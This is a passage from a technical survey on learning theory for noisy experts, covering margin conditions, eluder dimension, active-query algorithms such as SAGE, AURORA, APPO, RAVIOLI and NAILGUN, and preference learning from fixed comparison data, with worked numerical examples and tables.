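Linear rules have a small eluder dimension. In two dimensions, if we know the value of u·x at (1, 0) and (0, 1), we can calculate it at any other point, such as (0.6, 0.8). In d dimensions, d independent directions are enough. Allowing small errors in the earlier values lets the sequence run somewhat longer, which raises the eluder dimension to order d·log(1/ε). Since Reg is of order d·log T, SAGE's query bound for linear rules is about T_ε + d²/ε², which matches Dekel and colleagues' bound up to logarithmic factors.

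At the other extreme, suppose again that at most one of a thousand items has the label "yes", and that in fact none does. The next unchecked item could always be the exception, so the eluder dimension is 1,000. The eluder dimension is much larger for some simple neural networks. A single unit that computes max(0, v·x − 0.8), with v and x of length 1, is zero except on a small cap of the sphere around v. The number of caps whose centres lie outside one another grows exponentially with d. Finding zeros at some of these centres doesn't rule out a nonzero value at another, so the eluder dimension also grows exponentially with d.

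The query bound follows from a sorting argument. A query is surprising if some plausible rule differs from the true rule there by more than z. Each plausible rule has a total squared difference from the true rule of at most B on past queries, where B is of order Reg. As each surprising query arrives, it goes into the first row where it would still be surprising given only the queries already in that row. By the definition of E, no row can be longer than E.

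If a situation doesn't fit in a row, the plausible rule that is wrong about it by more than z must already have a squared difference of more than z² on that row. The rule's total squared difference is at most B, so this can happen for at most B/z² rows. So B/z² + 1 rows are enough, and there are at most (B/z² + 1)·E surprising queries. Setting z = ε/4 gives a bound of order Reg·E/ε². On the remaining queries, the oracle's own estimate is off by at least ε/4, and the bound on its squared errors limits these queries to about Reg/ε².

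### How many questions a soft margin saves

When the situations come from a fixed distribution that satisfies the soft condition, T_ε is about ε^ρ·T, taking c = 1. The regret bound becomes ε^(1+ρ)·T + Reg/ε. The two terms are equal when ε^(2+ρ) = Reg/T, which gives

regret ≈ Reg^((1+ρ)/(2+ρ)) · T^(1/(2+ρ)).

Sekhari and colleagues prove this for a variant of SAGE that updates its query rule only at the start of each of a series of epochs. In the query bound, a quantity called the disagreement coefficient, written κ here, replaces the eluder dimension. It measures how large a share of situations remains in dispute among rules that are close to the true one on average, and it is never more than four times the eluder dimension. Balancing ε^ρ·T against Reg·κ/ε² gives

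queries ≈ (Reg·κ)^(ρ/(2+ρ)) · T^(2/(2+ρ)).

With T = 1,000,000, Reg = 10 and κ = 10, and with constants and logarithms dropped:

| ρ | Regret | Queries | Share of rounds with a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,160 | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 460 | 46,000 | 4.6% |
| 2 | 180 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 3 | 100 | 4,000 | 0.4% |
| No limit | 10 | 100 | 0.01% |

The last row describes a noiseless expert, because c stays fixed at 1 as ρ grows.

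At ρ = 1, the learner skips more than 95 per cent of the questions, yet its regret per round falls as T^(−2/3), the same rate as for a passive learner that sees every label. With N queries, the regret per round falls as N^(−(1+ρ)/2). Dekel and colleagues had already obtained these exponents for linear models, and they point out that the rate in N matches the limit Castro and Nowak proved for active learning.

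### When many questions are unavoidable

Sekhari and colleagues use a related quantity, the star number, to show that a cleverer query rule cannot avoid the eluder dimension in the worst case. The star number is the size of the largest set of situations where the true rule has a margin above ζ on all of them and, for each one, F contains a rule that favours the other option there but nearly matches the true rule on all the others. The eluder dimension is at least as large as the star number, because it compares each situation only with the earlier ones in a sequence. For many common classes the two are of the same order.

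In the example with a thousand items, the star number is 1,000. Suppose the expert favours "no" on every item by a margin of 0.2. To be fairly sure about one item, the learner needs on the order of 1/0.2² = 25 answers about it, and answers about other items don't help. If the learner neglects an item on which the expert actually favours "yes", it loses 0.2 each time that item comes up. Keeping regret low on every instance therefore takes about 25,000 queries, before multiplying by a constant factor, which is 1/40 in the theorem. In general, if s is the star number, any algorithm that guarantees regret of at most about ζT/s needs on the order of s/ζ² queries on some instance with margin ζ.

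Sekhari and colleagues also construct a class of only √T rules for which any algorithm with fewer than √T queries has a regret of at least √T, even though the margin is a fixed constant. For a million rounds, the class has 1,000 rules and SAGE's regret would be of order log(1,000), or about 7, but no algorithm can come close to that with fewer than 1,000 queries. A hard margin guarantees low regret for any class, but it keeps the number of queries small only if the expert's answers about one situation help predict the answers about others.

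The upper and lower bounds still don't quite match. The upper bound uses the eluder dimension where the lower bound uses the star number, and it has an extra factor of Reg. For linear rules, this extra factor makes the upper bound d²/ε² rather than d/ε².

### AURORA: asking which of two actions is better

SAGE's expert names an action, as in a demonstration. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that can ask only for comparisons. In each round of this contextual dueling bandit, the learner sees a situation, plays two of A possible actions, and may ask the expert which is better. It incurs regret for both actions.

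These theorems use gaps instead of margins. A preference function f*(x, a, b), between −1 and 1, gives the lead of action a over action b in situation x. In the usual case it is the reward gap r(x, a) − r(x, b), and a link function turns it into the probability that the expert prefers a. The preference function must be transitive, so the expert cannot favour a over b, b over c and c over a. The counterpart of a hard margin is a uniform gap Δ, which requires the best action in every situation to lead every other action by at least Δ.

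If the link is linear, a gap of Δ gives a margin of exactly Δ. Under the standard Bradley–Terry link, the margin is at most about 0.46, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the gap therefore can't exceed 1. This version of the model can't describe a nearly noiseless expert.

The algorithm, AURORA, keeps a version space, the set of rules that have stayed close to the oracle's forecasts on past queries. The candidates are the actions that these rules rank first. If there is only one candidate, AURORA plays it as both members of the pair and doesn't ask the expert; otherwise it asks. A sole candidate is the best action with high probability, because the true rule is in the version space with high probability.

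When AURORA asks, it has to choose which pair to play, and it has two ways of doing so. It starts by drawing both actions at random from the candidates, which tests all of them equally. Meanwhile it adds up the widths W, where W is now the largest disagreement within the version space about any pair of candidates. The width is an upper limit on what a candidate can cost, so the sum is a pessimistic estimate of the regret so far. Once the sum reaches √(AT/β), where β is the threshold of the version space and of order Reg, AURORA switches to a more cautious method called inverse gap weighting. In the case with rewards, an action whose estimated reward is s below the best estimate gets probability

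1/(A + γ·s),

and the action that looks best gets the rest. With four actions, γ = 100 and shortfalls of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5, the probabilities are about 11, 4 and 2 per cent, which leaves 83 per cent for the apparent best.

### What a uniform gap guarantees

Ignoring the number of actions, β and logarithms, AURORA has

regret of about min(√T, d/Δ),

queries of about min(T, d²/Δ²),

where d now stands for the eluder dimension. The algorithm doesn't need to know Δ.

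To see where these bounds come from, suppose AURORA asks. The best action a is a candidate, and some other rule in the version space ranks another action b first. The true rule puts a ahead of b by at least Δ, while the other rule puts b level or ahead, so the two disagree by at least Δ and W ≥ Δ. The sorting argument limits how often this can happen, and during uniform exploration the widths add up to at most about

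S = A²·β·d/Δ.

The factor A² arises because AURORA draws its pair at random, and the pair in dispute may be only one of about A² possibilities.

If S is below √(AT/β), AURORA never switches and the regret is of order S. If S is larger, the inequality S ≥ √(AT/β) turns into T ≤ β·S²/A. Then even a query in every round makes no more than

β·S²/A = A³·β³·d²/Δ²

queries, and the worst-case regret √(ATβ) is at most β·S = A²·β²·d/Δ. So the square of d in the query bound comes from the case in which the learner has had too few rounds to benefit from the gap.

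The factors left out of the short formulas matter in practice. With A = 4, β = 10, d = 10 and Δ = 0.2, the full query bound is 160 million, so it doesn't limit queries in a run of a million rounds. When the rules are linear, β is proportional to the dimension, so the full regret bound grows as the cube of the dimension.

Sekhari and colleagues prove that every algorithm has regret of order √(AT) on some instance. They also show that if an algorithm's regret never exceeds this order, then on some instance with gap Δ = √(A/T) it has regret of order A/Δ and makes on the order of A/Δ² queries. At this gap, A/Δ² equals T, the number of rounds. For four actions and a million rounds, the gap is 0.002. AURORA's dependence on Δ and T matches these lower bounds up to logarithmic factors, but its dependence on A does not.

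### Why close calls cost more with comparisons

AURORA also has a guarantee without a uniform gap. If T_ε counts the rounds in which the best action leads the runner-up by at most ε, then for every ε > 0

regret ≲ β·T_ε + A²·β²·d/ε,

queries ≲ β·T_ε²/A + A³·β³·d²/ε².

Close calls add ε·T_ε to SAGE's regret bound and β·T_ε to AURORA's. A thousand rounds with gaps of 0.01 or less therefore add about 10 to SAGE's bound but at least 1,000 to AURORA's. AURORA's query bound contains T_ε squared, so in a run of a million rounds, a few thousand close calls make the bound larger than the number of rounds and therefore useless.

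This is because AURORA must play an action to ask the expert about it, whereas SAGE plays its best guess and the expert then names an action regardless of what SAGE played. In a close call, the candidates AURORA is unsure about may include actions far worse than the top two, so the gap between the top two doesn't limit how much AURORA loses by playing a candidate. Close calls also contribute T_ε·Reg in a version of SAGE where the learner hears only whether its choice matched the expert's, although that learner makes no comparisons.

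Under the soft condition, where T_ε is about ε^ρ·T, balancing the two terms of AURORA's regret bound gives a regret of order T^(1/(1+ρ)), compared with T^(1/(2+ρ)) for SAGE. At ρ = 1, AURORA's bound is √T, no better than the worst case, while SAGE's is T^(1/3). The condition improves AURORA's guarantee only when ρ is above 1.

### Removing the number of actions

When a language model answers a prompt, the possible actions are all the responses it could write, so a bound that contains A² is of little use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) removes this factor by assuming that the reward is linear in d known features of the prompt and response. Its algorithm, APPO, has regret of order d²/Δ and makes on the order of d²/Δ² queries, up to logarithms, where Δ is again a uniform gap and neither bound grows with T.

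APPO draws one response at random as a baseline. For every other response, it estimates the lead over the baseline and adds an allowance for uncertainty, so that the total is at least the true lead with high probability. It then picks the response with the highest total. If the uncertainty about the chosen pair is below a threshold Γ, it plays the pair without asking the expert. Otherwise it replaces the chosen response with a fresh one drawn from its current policy, asks the expert to compare the new pair, and updates the policy.

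The threshold Γ ensures that APPO still chooses the best response when it skips a question. The allowance is b times the uncertainty, so the total for the chosen response exceeds its true lead by at most 2bΓ. The best response's total is at least its true lead, and the chosen response has the highest total, so the chosen response falls short of the best by at most 2bΓ. APPO sets Γ so that 2bΓ < Δ, and every inferior response falls short by at least Δ, so the chosen response must be the best. Each query reduces the uncertainty in some direction, which limits the number of queries to about d/Γ². Since b is of order √d, Γ must be of order Δ/√d, so the limit on queries is of order d²/Δ².

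APPO therefore requires knowing Δ in advance, whereas AURORA does not. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values when it is unknown. If Δ is set too high, the argument guarantees only that each skipped question adds less than the chosen value to the regret. With Δ set to 0.1, a million skipped questions could add as much as 100,000.

The two bounds also define regret differently. Ji and colleagues count only the first response in each pair, because a user who sees several responses will take the preferred one. AURORA's definition counts both actions. Under that definition, APPO's regret would grow in proportion to T, because the second response, the baseline, is random in every round.

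The query bound also grows quickly with the dimension d. With Δ = 0.1, it is of order 10,000 when d = 10 and about 1.7 billion when d = 4,096, the size of the internal vectors in a typical language model with seven billion parameters. The theorem shows that the number of possible responses need not matter, but it doesn't guarantee that a practical number of comparisons will be enough for models of that size.

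### When random outcomes create the margin

In all these models the expert's answers are random. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024) instead study an evaluator who always prefers the better of two results, in tasks where the results depend on chance. Their setting has many steps, but the difficulty appears even in a single choice.

Suppose action a gives a reward of 10 with probability one tenth and 0.9 otherwise, while action b always gives 1. Action a is better on average, with an expected reward of 1.81, but an evaluator who sees one outcome of each will prefer b 90 per cent of the time. The margin is therefore 0.8 in favour of the wrong action, and repeating the query only makes the learner more confident in that action.

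Zhang and colleagues therefore have the evaluator compare the average results of two batches, each with M outcomes of one action. For moderate M, action a wins whenever its batch contains at least one payment of 10, which has probability 1 − 0.9^M. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to 1/(p − ½)², where p is the probability that the better action wins, so the number of outcomes needed from each action is proportional to M/(p − ½)². The last column below gives this quantity, which is useful only for comparing rows.

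| Batch size M | Chance that a wins | Margin in favour of a | Relative number of outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −0.80 | Learner picks b |
| 4 | 34% | −0.31 | Learner picks b |
| 7 | 52% | 0.04 | 14,900 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.30 | 440 |
| 25 | 93% | 0.86 | 140 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.99 | 200 |

Larger batches raise the margin and so reduce the number of comparisons, but beyond a batch size of about 25, the extra outcomes per comparison outweigh that reduction. Zhang and colleagues prove that the better action wins more than half the time once the batch size M is of order (R/Δ)², where R is the largest possible reward and Δ is the gap in average reward. In this example, their bound is about 150 before constant factors, but a batch of 7 is enough.

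The BSAD algorithm stops comparing actions in a state once one action's estimated win rate against every other exceeds one half by more than the statistical error. With A actions, this takes on the order of A²/(p − ½)² comparisons per state, where p is now the winning action's win rate against its strongest rival. Since p − ½ is half the margin m, the number of comparisons grows as 1/m², as it does for a majority vote. If the learner then plays the winner for the rest of the T episodes, its regret grows only as log T.

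## Theorems on imitating a noisy expert over many steps

In a task with many decisions, each choice affects which situations come next. A driver who misses an exit ends up on a different road, and a learner that has seen only drivers who took the exit has no data about that road. Each demonstration records a whole episode of H decisions, n is the number of demonstrations, and R is the largest possible total reward in an episode.

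### Copying the expert's own behaviour

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, in which the learner fits a policy to the recorded actions by supervised learning. For a long time, theory suggested that this works badly in long tasks. If the learner errs at a rate e per step in states the expert visits, its probability of erring at least once in an episode is up to H·e, and it can lose all of R after the first error. With a finite class Π of candidate policies, e is of order log|Π|/n, so the regret is of order R·H·log|Π|/n. If each step can bring a reward of 1, then R = H and the regret grows as H².

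Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, removed the factor H. They studied the version of behavior cloning that language model developers use, in which the learner picks the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state and Π contains the expert's policy, the regret is at most of order R·log|Π|/n. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations, R = 1 and H = 50, this bound is 0.014 and the older one is 0.69, ignoring constants.

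The proof works with whole episodes instead of single steps. The regret is at most R·D, where D is the probability that the learner and the expert would choose differently at least once in an episode. D is the same whichever policy is acting, because both pass through the same states until they first disagree. Accuracy measured in the expert's states therefore carries over to the learner's own states without a factor of H.

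Foster and colleagues bound D using the squared Hellinger distance, which for two distributions P and Q is the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all outcomes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over episodes is at most 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n. If the expert is deterministic, D is at most four times this distance.

Asking the expert questions during training does not improve this rate in general. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies. When each step can bring a reward of 1, every learner has regret of order H/n on this task, even if it can ask the expert what to do in any state it reaches.

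Asking the expert questions does help when the policy for each step has its own parameters, because log|Π| then grows with H. DAgger, an algorithm that Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011, queries the expert about the states that the learner reaches. With separate parameters for each step, a version of DAgger has regret of order μ·log|Π|/n, up to logarithms, where μ is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. This loss may be far below R on a wide road, where a good driver soon recovers from a swerve. A language model uses the same parameters for every word, so it doesn't get this advantage.

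If the expert's choices vary, the regret bound gains a term of order √(σ²·log|Π|/n). Here σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the outcome. It is the expected sum, over all steps, of the squared difference between the value of the action drawn and the expert's average value in that state. The number of demonstrations needed for a regret of ε rises from order 1/ε to order σ²/ε², and again no learner can do better in general. In the example above, σ² = 0.25 adds about 0.06 to the regret. A small margin does not imply a large σ². For example, an expert who flips a coin between two equally good routes has a margin of 0 and a σ² of 0.

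*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) studies a learner that has demonstrations and can practise in the environment, but sees no rewards and cannot question the expert. The learner can find out by practising how the environment responds to its actions, but in the worst case it still needs on the order of σ²/ε² demonstrations.

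### When the target is the favoured action

All these results measure the learner against the expert's actual behaviour, including any slips. Suppose an expert does a 50-step calculation, slips on each step with probability 0.02, and gets the wrong answer after any slip. The expert and a perfect copy would each be right 36 per cent of the time, while a policy that always took the expert's favoured action would be right every time.

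At this noise level, demonstrations may be enough to find the favoured policy, since more than a third of them contain no slips. But if the expert slips on 20 per cent of steps, only about one in 70,000 is free of slips.

Sekhari and colleagues give a lower bound based on this difficulty. Their task is a binary tree with H levels, in which the learner goes left or right at each node and one final state has an average reward of ¾ instead of ½. The expert takes the favoured branch with probability ¾ at every node, so the margin, the difference between the two branches' probabilities, is always 0.5. (Their appendix halves this difference, so it gives the margin as ¼.) They state that a learner with only demonstrations needs on the order of 2^H of them to find, with probability at least ¾, a policy within ⅛ of the best.

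The number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially, but on this tree the base is 4/3, not 2. A demonstration follows the favoured path to the end with probability about (3/4)^H, so the last node on the path appears about once in (4/3)^H demonstrations. Until it appears, the learner can only guess which branch to take there. Once every node on the path has appeared a few dozen times, the learner can recover the whole path by majority vote. The learner therefore needs about (4/3)^H demonstrations, and that number times a slowly growing factor is enough. For H = 50, (4/3)^H is about 1.8 million, whereas 2^H is about 10^15.

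A large margin doesn't help here because it reduces the number of answers the learner needs at each node but does little to provide data from the later nodes. A learner that can ask questions can go to the node it is unsure about and ask there. By the Hoeffding bound, 56 answers per node, or 2,800 in all, keep the total chance of error over 50 decisions below 5 per cent.

With two options and a margin of m, a demonstration of H decisions contains no slip with probability ((1 + m)/2)^H. For this probability to stay above a fixed positive value as H grows, 1 − m has to shrink at least as fast as 1/H. Over 50 decisions, 36 per cent of demonstrations are free of slips at a margin of 0.96, but fewer than one in a million are at a margin of 0.5.

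The same problem arises when the noisy expert finishes the episode so that the learner can see how well an action turns out. On the tree, the expert almost never reaches the good final state from a node near the top, even after a correct first move.

### RAVIOLI: margins along the favoured path

The usual analysis of DAgger would require a large margin in every state the learner might reach. Sekhari and colleagues consider this requirement too strong. Someone teaching a program to drive may be confident on familiar roads but unsure in an emergency that a competent driver would rarely get into. Their algorithm RAVIOLI needs large margins only in the states the favoured policy visits.

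RAVIOLI runs a separate copy of SAGE for each of the H steps, so it asks the expert only when some plausible rule might favour another action. Let T_ε now be the number of steps, over T episodes, at which the favoured policy would meet a margin of at most ε if it acted from the start of each episode. Leaving out logarithms and constants that depend on the link,

regret ≲ H·T_ε + H·Σ Reg_h/ε²,

queries ≲ H·T_ε + H·Σ Reg_h·E_h/ε²,

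where the sums run over the H steps, and Reg_h and E_h are the oracle's excess loss and the eluder dimension at step h.

The proof again considers the first step h in an episode where the learner departs from the favoured policy. Until then the learner has passed through the same states as the favoured policy, so the favoured policy would reach this state too. If the margin there is at most ε, T_ε already includes the step. If the margin is larger, the learner must have asked the expert, since with high probability SAGE skips a question only when its guess is right. With two options and the simplest link, the learner's estimate was then off by more than ε. The squared errors at step h add up to about Reg_h, so such disagreements can happen at most about Reg_h/ε² times.

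Each of these departures can spoil the rest of the episode and so add up to order H to the regret. For single decisions, a wrong choice added only the margin. In RAVIOLI's setting, regret measures reward, and the model does not connect the size of the margin to the reward at stake. For example, a driver who takes one of two turnings 51% of the time and the other 49% may be choosing between a through road and a dead end.

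The same difference explains the 1/ε². For SAGE, the loss from a wrong choice with estimation error z is at most z²/ε. For RAVIOLI, the choice must count as one whole mistake, which is at most z²/ε² because z > ε.

A similar argument bounds the number of queries. The learner has made no mistakes before the first query of an episode, so it is still on the favoured path. If that query concerns a close call, T_ε includes that step, and the learner makes at most H queries in the episode.

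These bounds depend much more on the margin condition than SAGE's do. Suppose that at each step the favoured policy's states satisfy the soft condition with c = 1, and that Reg_h is the same number Reg at every step. Then T_ε is about H·T·ε^ρ, and balancing the two terms gives

regret ≈ H² · Reg^(ρ/(2+ρ)) · T^(2/(2+ρ)).

At ρ = 0, where there is no margin condition, the bound is proportional to T and so guarantees nothing, whereas SAGE's bound still grows as √T. At ρ = 1 the exponent of T is ⅔, compared with ⅓ for SAGE. With H = 50, Reg = 10 and a million episodes, a hard margin of 0.5 bounds the average regret per episode at about 0.1. The soft condition with ρ = 1 gives a bound of about 54, which is useless because the reward in an episode cannot exceed 50.

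### Several experts with different strengths

Sometimes no single expert is good at the whole task, as when one driver knows motorways and another knows city streets. Sekhari and colleagues extend RAVIOLI to M experts and compare it with a policy that combines the experts' answers using a rule the learner knows. Earlier theory by Ching-An Cheng and colleagues assumed that in every state at least one expert would do well if it took over for the rest of the episode.

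The choice of rule can change the favoured action. Suppose three drivers would brake with probabilities 0.9, 0.48 and 0.45. A majority vote over their favoured actions goes against braking, two to one. Choosing a driver at random leads to braking with probability 0.61. A third rule, from Dekel and colleagues, counts only experts whose margin exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, only the first driver counts, and the combined policy brakes.

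Under the margin condition, a state is now a close call at level ε if errors of up to ε in the experts' estimated probabilities could change the combined policy's choice. In the example, the simple majority changes if the learner overestimates the second driver's probability by slightly more than 0.02, while the majority of confident drivers changes only if some estimate is off by about 0.1. The condition does not limit how uncertain individual experts can be in states where the combined choice is secure.

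Apart from this new definition, the bounds have the same form as RAVIOLI's, with the oracle's excess loss summed over experts as well as steps. The learner asks all M experts each question, and this counts as one query in the query bound.

### AURORAE: learning from comparisons

Sekhari and colleagues' paper on comparisons also covers tasks with many steps. Their algorithm AURORAE runs one copy of AURORA for each step. It may ask the expert to compare two actions, and then carries out one of them at random. The expert judges each action by the total reward it expects from taking that action and then following its own policy. A link function turns the difference between the two totals into the probability of each answer.

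AURORAE's regret is at most H times AURORA's bound for single decisions, minus a non-negative quantity G. G is the sum, over the states the learner reaches, of the best available action's advantage over the expert's choice. The learner can therefore do better than the expert. For example, a delivery driver might habitually take a 40-minute route but say, if asked, that the other route takes only 30. A program that copies the driver would take 40 minutes, while AURORAE can learn to take the faster route.

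DAgger cannot guarantee an improvement over its expert, because it receives only the expert's actions. Earlier algorithms that could surpass their expert also needed to observe rewards.

The expert's later actions still limit the improvement. If a shortcut saves time only with a later turn that the driver never takes, the driver will rank it below the usual road, and AURORAE will learn to avoid it.

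Since the expert's preferences follow the reward, a wrong choice adds only the gap between the actions to the regret. The total regret is the sum of these gaps over all steps, and AURORAE's instance-dependent bound grows as 1/Δ, where Δ is the uniform gap, rather than as 1/ε², as in RAVIOLI's bound. But AURORAE's bound requires the gap to hold in every state, including states that the favoured policy never visits.

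This condition can be hard to meet when the expert can recover from any single bad action with little effect on the total. The totals for different actions are then close, so Δ is small and the comparisons are noisy. The same task is easy for DAgger when a noiseless expert names the actions, because μ is small.

### A clean policy mixed with noise

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different model of the noisy expert. At each step the expert follows a clean policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution ν, which may depend on the state. The learner must match the clean policy. The paper's main application is distillation, in which a student language model learns from a teacher model that occasionally makes mistakes.

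They first assume that the learner knows η and ν. It can then look for the policy whose noisy version best fits the demonstrations. As in the clean case, the fitted distribution over noisy episodes is within order log|Π|/n of the expert's in squared Hellinger distance. Converting this into a distance between the clean policies multiplies it by up to

(1 + ηκ)·(1 − η)^(−H−2),

where κ depends on how the noise compares with the policies and equals 1 if all the candidate policies are deterministic. The exponential arises for the same reason as on the tree, since a demonstration contains no noise with probability (1 − η)^H. The tree's expert is the case in which η = ¼ and the noise always picks the other branch.

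If the learner can instead ask the noisy expert about the states the learner itself reaches, the factor becomes (1 + ηκ)/(1 − η)². An expert error then makes one answer wrong but does not affect the next state. The table omits 1 + ηκ, which appears in both factors.

| Noise level η | Demonstrations, H = 50 | Demonstrations, H = 500 | Answers in the learner's own states, any H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3 | 25,000 | 1.04 |
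| 0.05 | 14 | 1.5 × 10^11 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 240 | 9 × 10^22 | 1.23 |
| 0.2 | 110,000 | 4 × 10^48 | 1.56 |

Demonstrations remain useful as long as η is at most about 1/H. For a chain of reasoning with 500 steps, even an error rate of 2 per cent multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by 25,000.

Sriraman and colleagues prove that the exponential dependence on the horizon is unavoidable. For every horizon H ≥ 2, there is a task with three actions in which the conversion factor is at least of order ηκ·(1 − η)^(−H−1). They use this task to derive a lower bound for every algorithm that uses only demonstrations. With κ = 1, the clean policy in this task can be deterministic, and the lower bound holds even though the learner knows the noise exactly.

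### The domination condition

The number κ comes from a condition called domination. For any two policies π and π′ under comparison, and any action a that at least one of them might take, the noise must satisfy

ν(a) ≤ κ·(π(a) + π′(a))

in every state. If both policies are deterministic, at least one of them takes a with probability 1, so the condition always holds with κ = 1.

The condition matters when the clean expert takes some action rarely and the noise produces it often. Suppose one candidate policy never takes action a and another takes it with probability 0.01. Without noise, a single appearance of a rules out the first policy, and under the second policy it takes about 100 answers to see one. With η = 0.2 and half the noise falling on a, the action appears with probability 0.1 under the first policy and 0.108 under the second. Telling these apart takes about 0.1 × 0.9/0.008², or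 1,400 answers, 14 times as many. Here κ = 50, and the factor (1 + ηκ)/(1 − η)² is about 17.

Without domination, the distance between the clean policies is bounded by about √(H·x)/(1 − η), where x is the distance between the noisy answers in the learner's own states. Sriraman and colleagues show that the √H factor is necessary in this case. Asking the expert questions still removes the exponential dependence, but a long task needs more questions than it does under domination.

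### NAIL and on-policy distillation

NAIL, the first of their algorithms, handles any clean policy in Π as long as the learner knows η and ν. It gives every candidate policy a weight, all equal at the start, and repeats three steps:

1. Act for one episode according to the weighted mixture of candidates.
2. Ask the noisy expert for an action in every state along the way.
3. For each candidate, work out the probability that its noisy version would give all H answers, take the H-th root, and multiply the candidate's weight by the result.

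After n episodes it returns the mixture from a randomly chosen round. Its expected distance from the clean policy is at most of order

(H/(1 − η))·√(log|Π|/n).

Reaching a distance of ε therefore takes about H²·log|Π|/(ε²·(1 − η)²) episodes. In the worst case, any algorithm needs at least on the order of η·H/(ε²·(1 − η)²), so a gap of a factor of H remains. Sriraman and colleagues remove this factor with another procedure that tests the candidates, but the number of episodes grows in proportion to |Π| instead of log|Π|. With a million candidates, this replaces a factor of about 14 with a factor of a million or more.

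NAIL's bound contains 1/ε², so it is smaller than the bound for demonstrations only in fairly long tasks. With deterministic policies, η = 0.2, a million candidates and a target distance of 0.1, the formulas without their constants give 5.4 million episodes for NAIL and 18 million demonstrations when H = 50. When H = 100, they give 22 million episodes and more than a trillion demonstrations.

NAIL keeps a weight for every candidate, which is impossible for a large neural network. Sriraman and colleagues derive a practical training objective from the same theory. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's answers and those of a noisy version of the student, in the states the student reaches. Minimising this divergence is close to on-policy distillation, an existing method in which the student writes a text and the teacher scores each word.

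The main difference from standard on-policy distillation is how the student model generates text during training. The standard method samples each word from the student's own probabilities, so sampling errors can take the text off course before the teacher evaluates it. The new theory suggests that the student should generate text in training the same way it will in use, for example by always choosing its most probable word. Sriraman and colleagues tested this variant on modular addition and school mathematics problems.

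### NAILGUN and the hard margin

In practice a learner seldom knows η or ν. The paper's second algorithm, NAILGUN, needs neither, but it assumes that the clean policy is deterministic, that the noise level is at most some η_max, and that the noise distribution gives no action a probability above b. It resembles NAIL, except that it always plays the action with the most weight and updates the weights by a different formula.

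These assumptions amount to a hard margin. The expert takes the clean action with probability at least 1 − η, since the noise can only add to it. Every other action has probability at most η·b. The clean action therefore leads by at least

1 − η − η·b = 1 − η·(1 + b) ≥ 1 − η_max·(1 + b).

The theorem requires η_max·(1 + b) to be below 1, which makes this lead positive. Writing m₀ for the guaranteed lead 1 − η_max·(1 + b), NAILGUN's expected distance from the clean policy after n episodes is of order

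log|Π|/(m₀²·n).

H does not appear in the bound. With η_max = 0.2, b = 0.01 and a million candidates, reaching a distance of 0.1 takes about 220 episodes, ignoring constant factors, compared with 5.4 million for NAIL at H = 50. Fewer episodes are needed because the clean policy is required to be deterministic.

Massart and Nédélec's bound for classification grows only as 1/m₀, but it weights each wrong label by its margin. Counting wrong labels equally makes that bound grow as 1/m₀² too. Sriraman and colleagues prove a lower bound of order η_max·b/(ε·m₀²) episodes for tasks with two steps, so the 1/m₀² dependence cannot be improved when η_max and b are fixed.

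The learner can tolerate more noise when the noise is spread more widely. If typing errors are spread evenly over 1,000 possible words, then b = 0.001 and η_max can be as high as 0.9. The clean word then appears at least 10 per cent of the time and any other word at most 0.09 per cent, so m₀ is about 0.1. If the noise can fall entirely on one wrong action, then b = 1 and η_max must be below one half. Above one half, the expert may favour the wrong action, and the learner could not detect this from the expert's answers.

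Under a hard margin, RAVIOLI's average regret per episode is bounded by about H·Σ Reg_h/(m₀²·T), and NAILGUN's by about H·log|Π|/(m₀²·n) if each step can bring a reward of 1. When each step has its own finite set of rules, log|Π| is the sum of the logarithms of the sets' sizes, which is about Σ Reg_h, so the two bounds agree up to logarithmic factors. NAILGUN has the advantage when all steps share the same parameters, as in a language model, because log|Π| need not grow with H.

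RAVIOLI queries the expert only when it is uncertain and needs large margins only along the favoured path, while NAILGUN queries at every step and assumes that the noise limits hold in every state. Of the two 2023 papers, only AURORAE is limited to noise from preference-based feedback. RAVIOLI's expert names actions, although Sriraman and colleagues describe both papers as limited to preference-based noise.

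Sriraman and colleagues expect that a more general margin condition could replace NAILGUN's assumptions about determinism and spread-out noise, but they leave the proof to future work. A version for the soft condition would also have to handle close calls, each of which can increase RAVIOLI's bound by as much as H.

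## Theorems on learning from a fixed set of comparisons

Developers of language models usually collect comparisons before training. The learner then can't repeat a comparison between two nearly equal responses or add a pair that nobody compared. It must use n records, each with a prompt, two responses and the expert's choice, to determine which response to give.

### Maximum likelihood on pairs

To train a reward model, the learner picks the rewards r that make the recorded choices most probable. With the logistic link, this means minimising the average of

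−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

A model's loss on a pair is 0.31 if it scores the chosen response 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen response 1 lower.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that the expected loss is a constant plus a multiple of the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's probabilities and the model's. The average weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data. With enough data, the learner therefore recovers the expert's probabilities if some set of rewards can produce them. Otherwise, it finds the closest approximation on the pairs in the dataset.

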